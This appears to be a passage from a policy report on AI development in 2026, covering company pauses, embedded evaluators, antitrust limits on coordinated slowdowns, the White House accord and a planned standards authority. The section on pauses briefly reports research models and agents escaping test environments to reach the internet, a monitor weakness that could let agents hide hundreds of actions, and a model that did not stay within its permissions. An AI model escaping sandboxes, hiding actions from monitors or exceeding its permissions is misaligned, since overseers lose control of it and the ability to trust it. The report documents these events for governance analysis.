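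The day after the letter appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had discussed the need to slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk starting one alone.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed three first steps: companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would cooperate internationally. Researchers had recently left Anthropic and warned that AI threatened human survival.

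| Step | Whose consent it needs | Response by November |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | One company and its evaluators | Anthropic committed itself, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI |
| Industry coordination on pace | Competing developers | Altman and Elon Musk supported the general idea, but no group of developers agreed on a pace |
| Global cooperation | Governments, including those of the United States and China | President Trump did not want to hold back the American industry |

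An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. Embedding evaluators was the easiest step for companies to accept because it does not require them to slow down or trust a competitor. Trump also supported outside evaluation, and in the voluntary accord signed at the White House on 29 September, leading developers promised to use independent auditors or evaluators.

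Coordinating the pace of development is harder. Musk's post that "Dario is right" did not commit his own AI company to anything. Lawyers also disagreed about whether competition law would let rivals agree to slow down.

### The case against a coordinated slowdown

Zuckerberg's position assumes that each company can hold back a model when it finds a problem. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. A company knows its own models best and can act within days, whereas an agreed pace would have to suit companies with very different models and safeguards. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly support his position, since neither company waited for its rivals. But under this approach, a company that has found no problem, perhaps because it has not looked carefully, would have no reason to pause.

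Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, also opposed a slowdown. Nvidia sells the chips that most frontier developers use, so it would lose sales if they trained fewer models. That does not make his argument wrong. More capable models can help people defend computers as well as attack them. In September, for instance, OpenAI's agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites rely on, and its maintainers released a corrected version. A slowdown would postpone discoveries like this, so it would help defenders overall only if attackers had to wait as well.

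Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting the largest companies write the rules. Those companies have the staff to negotiate with evaluators and governments, and could shape the requirements around what they already do. So far Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen their own evaluators and negotiated the terms themselves, which supports his point. A slowdown that applied only to the most capable models could give smaller companies time to catch up, but one that imposed the same costly checks on everyone would probably leave smaller companies further behind.

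The Trump administration's main objection concerned China. If American companies slowed down and Chinese companies did not, the United States could lose its lead and with it much of its influence over how AI is built. This is a free-rider problem between countries, and embedding evaluators in American companies cannot solve it. The objection is strongest against a slowdown by American companies alone, which few of the employees were requesting. They wanted an international effort because they expected this problem.

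Chinese observers also had doubts about American proposals, because a pause agreed while American companies are ahead could preserve that lead. Amodei gave them another reason for suspicion that summer by warning against authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States. He also wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the outputs of another's. The American government had cut foreigners off from some of Anthropic's models in June and had asked companies to keep new ones from British testers. A Chinese developer could reasonably wonder whether Americans would apply a joint rule impartially. Any agreement would need checks that each side could carry out without relying on the other's word.

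### Pauses by one company at a time

Every pause in 2026 was a decision by a single developer about its own models.

| Company | Start | What it stopped | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August | Training of its latest models to prepare them for release | After two weeks |
| OpenAI | August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives scores | 28 August |
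| Anthropic | Summer, disclosed on 31 August | Outside hacking tests, and training in riskier environments | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI | About 20 September | Training of its most capable models, and most use of them with tools | 1 October |
| OpenAI | Late September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No release known by December |
| Anthropic | November | Its next training run, and the general release of new advanced models | No end known by December |

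The September pause had the widest scope. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, and some moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found, blocked internet access and resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

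OpenAI decided for itself that these repairs were sufficient. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research published the results of a separate review from earlier in the year, which had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organizations had not verified this.

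GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case, because OpenAI held back a finished product rather than just a stage of training. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the release. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it gave up an improvement but still had a leading model on sale.

These decisions show that a frontier developer can stop work without collapsing. But an 11-day pause is short, and a company with a serious security fault has its own reasons to fix it, so the decisions provide little evidence that a company would wait six months while a rival continued. Anthropic's November delay may become a better test if it lasts, though the company's February rule would let it end the delay if a close competitor had weak safeguards.

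### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR started work inside Anthropic in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Instead, the company would let outsiders see that information and publish their conclusions.

The two companies had at first sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic became more flexible during the talks, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its own practices.

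On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. The agreements' terms are much narrower than those METR obtained from Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company equipment, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | Can publish without approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public |
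| SecureBio at Anthropic | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training records and approved employees | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for confidential details to be left out, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Models and records from one large training run, with a broader study of monitoring still under discussion | Can publish after OpenAI removes confidential information |
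| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected safety tests | Controls its report, but cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the work starts in early December and that the access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI does not pay Transluce's staff but must approve each of them. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal models, which is a serious limit because one of the models behind the Hugging Face attack was internal. It will send its complete findings to the safety committee of OpenAI's non-profit board, so somebody with authority over the company will see them even if the public doesn't.

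Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation with an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the team's ability to explain these limits in public as essential. Such an explanation lets readers discount the findings where necessary, but they still won't know what the team might have discovered with fuller access.

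Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presented the arrangements as a way to meet the company's commitments under the White House accord, which does not require employee-like access.

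The criticism is fair as a judgement of Altman's promise, but the work could still be useful. An outside team that can study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run may find failures that its staff missed, as METR and Redwood did in their earlier review. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is what a competitor would most want to know before slowing down.

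Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people who had worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC story reposted by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders cannot tell from the public statements who is right, but colleagues who find the two men's account plausible have a reason to keep quiet even if it is wrong.

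Anthropic has a different problem with independence. It named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Some evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who does significant other business with a developer should serve as its embedded evaluator. METR is more independent because it takes no payment from Anthropic for this work, but Anthropic still decides whether METR's staff can stay.

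### Penalty or assurance

Axios called the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which trusting rivals to slow down does not help unless those that don't are penalized. But companies would also refuse to slow down alone in a stag hunt, where each would slow down if assured that its rivals would too.

The size of the shared accident cost separates the two. Call that cost *L*, where the earlier two-developer example used 2, and keep *q* as the probability that the rival is careful. Being careful is then worth 3*q* − *L*(1 − *q*), and rushing is worth 3*q* + 1 − *L*. If rushing also carries an expected penalty of *E*, a developer does better by being careful when

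*Lq* + *E* > 1.

With no penalty, an accident cost of 2 gives the earlier threshold of one half. If the cost is 1.25, a developer needs to be more than 80 per cent sure of its rival. If the cost is 1 or less, even complete trust is not enough. A penalty can reduce the trust needed. A developer that faces an accident cost of 1.25 and is 60 per cent sure of its rival would be careful if the expected penalty were just over 0.25.

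The summer's incidents probably raised companies' estimates of *L*. An attack by one company's agents brought suspicion on every AI company, much as the Three Mile Island accident brought suspicion on every nuclear company. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they would accept a slowdown that applied to everyone. Companies in a stag hunt would say this, but so would a company hoping to exploit its rivals, so the statements alone are weak evidence that the companies are in a stag hunt.

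For these two companies, assurance looks like the more immediate gap. METR's work at Anthropic could begin to fill it, because METR can report on the company's practices and object publicly to redactions. Anthropic has no comparable source of information about OpenAI. Even a favourable report would cover a past period, but a developer considering a pause needs to know what its rival is doing now.

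Better information would not persuade a company that sees no need to slow down. If Meta means to continue at its own pace, accurate reports of this would lower *q* for everyone else and make a joint slowdown less likely. The remaining option is a penalty, but in 2026 nobody could penalize a developer merely for moving too fast. California's lawsuit might make OpenAI pay for losing control of its agents, but a similar case would not threaten a company that rushed and had no visible accident.

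## Whether competition law lets rivals agree to slow down, September to November 2026

A developer that wants assurance about its rivals could ask them to sign an agreement to slow down together, but that agreement might be illegal in the United States. US competition law (antitrust law) prohibits rivals from jointly limiting what they offer customers, and AI companies sell steady improvement as part of their product. In September 2026 Amodei asked for a waiver, officials doubted that safety work needed one, and four customers sued.

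### Why rivals may not agree to hold back

Suppose a group of cement makers together sells 100 tonnes a day at $100 a tonne, for $10,000. If they agree to sell only 80 tonnes and the price rises to $140, they take in $11,200 and spend less on production. They never discussed prices, but their customers now pay more in total for less cement. Each maker is tempted to sell extra at the high price, so the makers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Antitrust law deliberately keeps them in that dilemma, because customers gain when the makers sell the extra cement.

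The two AI developers in the earlier example have the same dilemma, but when they rush, some of the harm falls on people who buy nothing from them. Those people might be better off if the developers could make and keep an agreement to slow down. Courts have no simple way to count that benefit in an antitrust case, where they mainly ask how an agreement affects competition and buyers.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the act as banning only unreasonable restraints. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, explains that courts decide what is unreasonable in two ways.

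Some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, are unlawful whatever their effects. A plaintiff has to prove only that the rivals made the agreement, and good intentions are no defence. In 1990 the Supreme Court applied this flat ban to lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to take poor defendants' cases until the city raised their fees. Better pay might have improved those defendants' representation, but the Court did not accept that as an excuse.

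For most other agreements, courts weigh benefits against harms, a method called the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also benefits competition, for example by leading to a better product. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm. This method also applies to a restriction that is part of a legitimate joint project.

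Even under the rule of reason, safety is an awkward defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code forbade members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to consider whether competition was good or bad for the public. AI companies could argue that joint testing gives customers a more reliable product. They would have more trouble with the main argument for pacing, that competition itself makes AI dangerous.

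### Four kinds of agreement

No court has yet ruled on an agreement about AI safety, so the last column of the table is a judgement about how existing law would probably apply.

| What the companies agree to do | Example | Likely treatment | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share information about threats | One company warns the others about a flaw that lets agents leave a test environment | Weighing of benefits and harms | Appears lawful if they leave out prices, release dates and business plans |
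| Use common safety tests | Every company runs the same test of hacking ability, then decides for itself what to do about the result | Weighing of benefits and harms | Probably lawful if the tests are open to all and do not shut out smaller rivals |
| Delay a release until the model passes the tests | A model that can attack software on its own stays unreleased until it meets agreed safety conditions | Weighing, if the delay is a necessary part of joint safety work; otherwise perhaps the flat ban | Doubtful |
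| Cap capability or computing power | No company trains a model with more than an agreed amount of computing | Probably the flat ban | Very doubtful without a new statute |

The law is most settled for information about threats. A legal analysis on Mondaq compares sharing incident reports, model weaknesses and defence methods to the way American companies already exchange cybersecurity warnings. It considers discussions of release dates, training budgets and the pace of innovation much riskier, because companies compete on them.

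Companies that agree on common tests remain free to choose their own pace. Members of the DNA suppliers' screening protocol similarly promise to check orders but set their own prices and output. A test could still harm competition if only the largest developers could afford to run it, or if they designed it around their own models.

The third kind is the hardest to classify. Amodei's second step, coordination among developers, could include checkpoints at which a developer whose model has a certain dangerous ability would have to prove the model safe before going further. A company could call such a checkpoint quality control, while a customer could call it a promise by rivals not to sell their best products. Holland & Knight advise that the form of the agreement matters significantly. A court would view companies that jointly invest in safety research but set their own timetables more favorably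 than companies that promise to slow down together.

A ceiling on computing power looks much more like the cement makers' agreement. It would also be one of the easier limits for outsiders to check, since large training runs need large data centres. Companies therefore have most reason to fear making the agreements that would do most to slow a race. Holland & Knight think a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court classifies as a bare restriction on output.

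### The request for a waiver

Amodei anticipated the problem in his essay of 12 September. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated discussions between AI companies, or at least enabled them. The government would not have to take part, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

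OpenAI was less worried. Altman said the company did not think it had to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and that the three companies did not need a waiver to talk about it.

The two companies may have been thinking of different activities. OpenAI's confidence is reasonable for talks about threats and tests, but Amodei also wanted the industry to coordinate its pace, which carries much greater legal risk. By October, AI companies had expanded their requests, asking both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

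Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. The Indian Express reported that he thought they were seeking barriers against new competitors. He was giving his personal opinion, and said the president would set AI policy.

Aidan Gomez of Cohere had similarly objected to large companies writing the rules. An exemption from competition law adds to that danger if it lets them write the rules in private, though the danger is smaller if the slowdown binds only the most advanced developers.

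Stanley Woodward, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more encouraging. He thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety, and said that anyone at a leading AI company who had a concern "would get a meeting". The department was reportedly considering new guidance.

Two antitrust officials from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who had chaired the FTC, argued that existing laws dealt with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who had held Woodward's job, said that companies did not have to coordinate to make their products safe, and that antitrust law did not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Hanley and Rao (2026) went further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the Washington Monthly, and called the request for an exemption "a ruse".

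Kanter's first point, like Zuckerberg's case against a joint slowdown, assumes that a company can be careful alone without losing its position. It does not help a company that would lose its position by waiting as long as it thinks safe, which is the situation Amodei described. None of these officials said that rivals could lawfully agree on a pace. When they called existing law sufficient, they meant that it allowed the easier kinds of cooperation, and some of them were probably content for it to prohibit the rest.

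The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, put the question to antitrust experts and printed their answers anonymously. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One preferred direct government regulation of frontier models, saying the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to make the models safe. Another thought companies needed an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination.

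The sharpest disagreement was over whether courts could consider safety at all. One expert thought the ordinary rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another replied, in effect, that the engineers' case might bar judges from weighing greater safety against lost competition, and that antitrust agencies lacked the expertise to weigh them. This expert also feared that if safety could excuse a restriction, companies would soon cite other social goals too. If the second expert is right, courts could strike down even an honest and effective pacing agreement.

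### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) in a federal court in California. They sued on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying subscribers. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they accuse the companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow their progress and so reducing the value of a subscription.

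The plaintiffs say the companies made their deal in public, whereas antitrust plaintiffs usually have to look for evidence of a secret one. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, and the supportive replies that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind posted the same day as acceptances. They also point to regular meetings of company representatives since July and to Lehane's statement about several weeks of joint work. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs also use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence, because it suggests he knew the plan was legally risky.

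Subscription prices did not rise, so the plaintiffs claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a subscriber pays $20 a month for a service that is worth $2 a month less than the one competition would have produced. With 10 million subscribers, the loss is $240 million a year. A successful antitrust plaintiff receives three times the damage, or $720 million here, and can collect all of it from any one of the companies. The plaintiffs also want the court to order an end to the alleged agreement.

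The plaintiffs argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which closely follows the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case. They do not claim that the companies invented their safety concerns, and they do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down, but think each company should be accountable for its own conduct.

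The case is open to doubt because Section 1 covers agreements, and it is not clear that the companies made one. Musk's post did not commit his company to anything, and the one specific step Altman promised, admitting outside evaluators, does not depend on what rivals do. The pauses of 2026 also look like separate decisions. The meetings since July may be better evidence of an agreement if the companies discussed timetables rather than threats.

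The plaintiffs' other weakness is that they cannot yet point to a worse product. Levine (2026) writes in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that they concede this, since they date the agreement to September and new models take months to develop. They argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives. To win damages, they would have to show how quickly the models would have improved without it, which even the companies may not know.

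SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, which would have settled its dispute privately, out of court. The plaintiffs opposed this in October. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that a judge had refused to separate the company from the case. No ruling was known by then on whether the companies had made an agreement or whether such an agreement would be unlawful. The court had scheduled a first case conference for 23 December.

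The suit may discourage cooperation even if it fails. A company that publicly says it will slow down if its rivals do the same now knows that a plaintiff may call this statement an offer and the rivals' replies an acceptance. Its lawyers may advise it to say less, although rivals need such statements to judge whether they can safely slow down.

### The legal routes

Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed plan, and the department answers in a business review letter. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. A letter would suit a defined project, such as a shared incident-reporting system. It covers only what the companies describe in advance, so it could not approve the meetings that had already taken place. Even after a favourable letter, the department can change its position, and customers and state attorneys general can still sue. One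 of the Chamber's experts asked for "prompt (!)" replies, which matters because a new model may appear every few months.

The two agencies already have a joint policy on cybersecurity, issued in 2014. It reassures companies that they can usually share technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to block it, but it does not cover prices, output or strategic plans. The agencies could extend it to dangerous behaviour by AI models without much difficulty, but its reasoning would not apply to an agreement on pace. Courts may find such guidance persuasive but do not have to follow it.

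The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives stronger protection because Congress passed it. Courts must weigh the benefits and harms of a qualifying joint research project instead of applying the flat ban. If the companies notify the government in time, a successful plaintiff receives only the actual damage, which would be $240 million in the example instead of $720 million. Rivals could use the act to build safety tests together. But it generally excludes agreements that restrict what members research outside the project, so it would not protect a promise to stop training larger models.

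Another of the Chamber's experts suggested a standards body, which could write common tests with advice from customers, academics and smaller companies. Hassabis had proposed one for the industry in July, and plans for a standards authority followed later in the year. Companies can also use such bodies as a cover for excluding rivals. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their supporters to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court ruled against one of them in 1988. The research act limits damages against a standards body, but not against the companies that take part. A body that published tests would face less legal risk than one whose members promised not to release a model without its approval.

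Only Congress could protect companies from private lawsuits over an agreement on the pace of development. A Justice Department waiver would bind only the department, and an agency can interpret an existing exemption but not create one. Congress has written narrow exemptions, including one in 2015 for companies that exchange information about cyber threats. An exemption for pacing could require companies to publish their agreement and admit smaller developers, and it could expire unless Congress renewed it. Several of the Chamber's experts still distrusted the idea, partly because technical change could soon make the terms obsolete.

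Congress could instead require every developer to pass certain tests before releasing a powerful model. Companies would then have no need to agree with one another, although Ferguson's worry about protecting incumbents would remain. In September, President Trump had rejected calls for regulation, so neither kind of statute looked likely soon.

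## New accords and a planned standards authority, September to December 2026

President Trump rejected new regulation but was willing to ask AI companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September 2026, he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. Each company promised to control its own models but made no commitment about how fast it would develop them, so the accord carried much less antitrust risk than an agreement to slow down. Meanwhile, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a private standards body, and AI companies backed two broader declarations in November and December.

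### Four layers of control

The six executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They agreed, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, that a company training and deploying frontier models should have

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, and that stop them from breaking into computer systems
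- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure staff fix any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Several layers can catch more problems than one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the controls miss 20 per cent of problems, the internal team misses half of those, and the auditor misses half of what remains. Then 5 per cent get past all three. But this assumes the layers fail independently. If the internal team and the auditor both rely on the company's monitoring records, neither will notice a problem the records missed, and the share stays at 20 per cent. One of the weaknesses METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring could have caused this kind of shared failure.

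The company also chooses its own auditor and appoints the committee. None of the four layers requires it to publish the auditor's findings or to stop work on a model that does badly.

The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. They also did not say how independent an auditor has to be, so Anthropic could presumably count its business partner Accenture as one. They promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which may eventually settle some of these questions. Government testing falls under a separate voluntary scheme, which Trump ordered in June, according to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

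Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. This is a real gap because both companies develop their own models. Zuckerberg's and Huang's signatures are more surprising, since both had opposed a coordinated slowdown. The wording probably made it easier for them to sign. The accord begins from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, which is close to what Zuckerberg had been arguing.

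Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law later. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord as a step towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

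### The first deadlines

On 3 December officials from Trump's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will implement its controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

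News reports disagree about whether these dates are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, says they are. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), describes them as official deadlines within a nonbinding accord. Semafor's description seems more accurate because, as LaCasse notes, nobody has announced a penalty for missing them.

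The dates still make the accord easier to check than most of the 2023 White House commitments. A company can say whether it has hired an auditor without revealing anything useful to an attacker. OpenAI and Anthropic had already announced outside evaluators by November, so the other four companies may have more to do to meet the December deadline.

A company could meet every deadline and still be careless, for example by hiring an auditor on 31 December and showing the auditor very little. It is also unclear who decides what the minimum standards should contain. The task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February, which would be a convenient time to say publicly which companies had met the deadlines.

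### Broken promises and deception law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to use its power over deceptive business practices to punish a company that breaks its promises under the accord. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone, and it presumes that claims about safety matter to customers.

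The FTC could most easily prove deception if a company made a false statement about the present. If a company told customers in January that an independent auditor was checking its models, and it had not hired one, the FTC would have a fairly simple case. A company that intended to hire an auditor by 31 December but took until March would be harder to pursue, because its promise may have been honest when it was made. The companies said only that they would aim to hold the board meetings by the end of January, so a late meeting would hardly be deceptive.

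A company could also argue that it made its promises to the president, not to its customers. Zuckerberg has made that argument harder for Meta. He posted that the accord "should give people more confidence" in the technology each lab is building, The Western Journal reports.

There is a precedent for using deception law to enforce a voluntary code. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million after the FTC accused it of misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. One of the FTC's complaints was that Google had falsely claimed to follow an advertising industry code that required it to be open about how it collected data. Google did not admit breaking the law, and the payment was about 0.05 per cent of its revenue that year.

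The FTC could seek that penalty only because Google was already under an FTC order from an earlier privacy case. For a first deception, the FTC can usually obtain an order to stop but not a fine, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of getting refunds for customers. Breaking an order carries a maximum fine of over $50,000 for each violation, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged breaches of a 2012 order. Google and Meta are still under FTC orders, but these concern privacy. The remedy is therefore weak against a company that breaks an AI safety promise for the first time, and much stronger if the company does it again.

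Even a strong penalty would not make a company keep its promise indefinitely. A company could openly withdraw from the accord, just as Google was free to drop its ban on weapons work, and it would then no longer be misleading anyone. The FTC would also have to choose to bring a case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that the president sets AI policy, so the FTC might leave a company alone as long as the White House was satisfied with it.

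State attorneys general could act instead, and many of them can seek fines for a first deception. California's SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Shareholders of a listed company can sue if it misled them about something important to its value. Because all these remedies punish false statements, they give companies a reason to promise less as well as to keep their promises.

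### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American body to test the most powerful models before release. He compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by the firms it oversees. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts this with Amodei's preference for a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block models from the day it opened. Hassabis also wanted federal oversight, but was content for participation to be voluntary at first.

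OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies had decided to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

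The companies had first tried to involve the government. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report, adds that Zuckerberg and Huang had publicly opposed the plan. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would get more involved. The result is weaker than what either Hassabis or Amodei had asked for.

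李 describes four planned tasks. The authority would

- support testing by third parties before developers release a model
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- accredit auditors.

The third task could be especially useful, because a promise to test for dangerous capabilities means little until somebody specifies which tests to run, how often to run them, and which results are cause for concern.

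The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but several members thought it lacked the resources to keep up. If both bodies tested models, developers might have to repeat similar work for each, and might cite whichever result suited them.

Another disagreement was over which companies to cover. Nobody has settled what counts as a frontier model, and the authority would write the benchmarks that decide it. The group did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of evaluations, though they could be included later if they released a more capable model. The authority could set its threshold so high that some developers of dangerous models escape the tests, or so low that small companies pay for tests they do not need.

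The people under consideration for senior posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was a possible scientific adviser. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes knows a great deal about testing models, but because METR evaluates models, it would be awkward for her to advise a body that decides which evaluators to accredit.

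As of early December, it is unclear whether the authority exists. One news aggregator reported a formal launch in October, but no known announcement by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic confirms it, so it is safest to describe the authority as still planned.

### How it differs from FINRA

The planned authority lacks the features that give FINRA most of its power.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned |
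|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that trade securities for the American public | Undecided, and no law requires it |
| Rules | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of them | The authority would write standards without government oversight |
| Inspection | Examines members and can demand their records | May test models, and would accredit outside auditors |
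| Penalties | Can fine, suspend or expel a member | Not announced |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then to a federal court | Not announced |

FINRA's other powers work because membership is compulsory. In 2021 it fined Robinhood, an online stockbroker, $57 million. To escape the fine by resigning, Robinhood would have had to give up most of its business.

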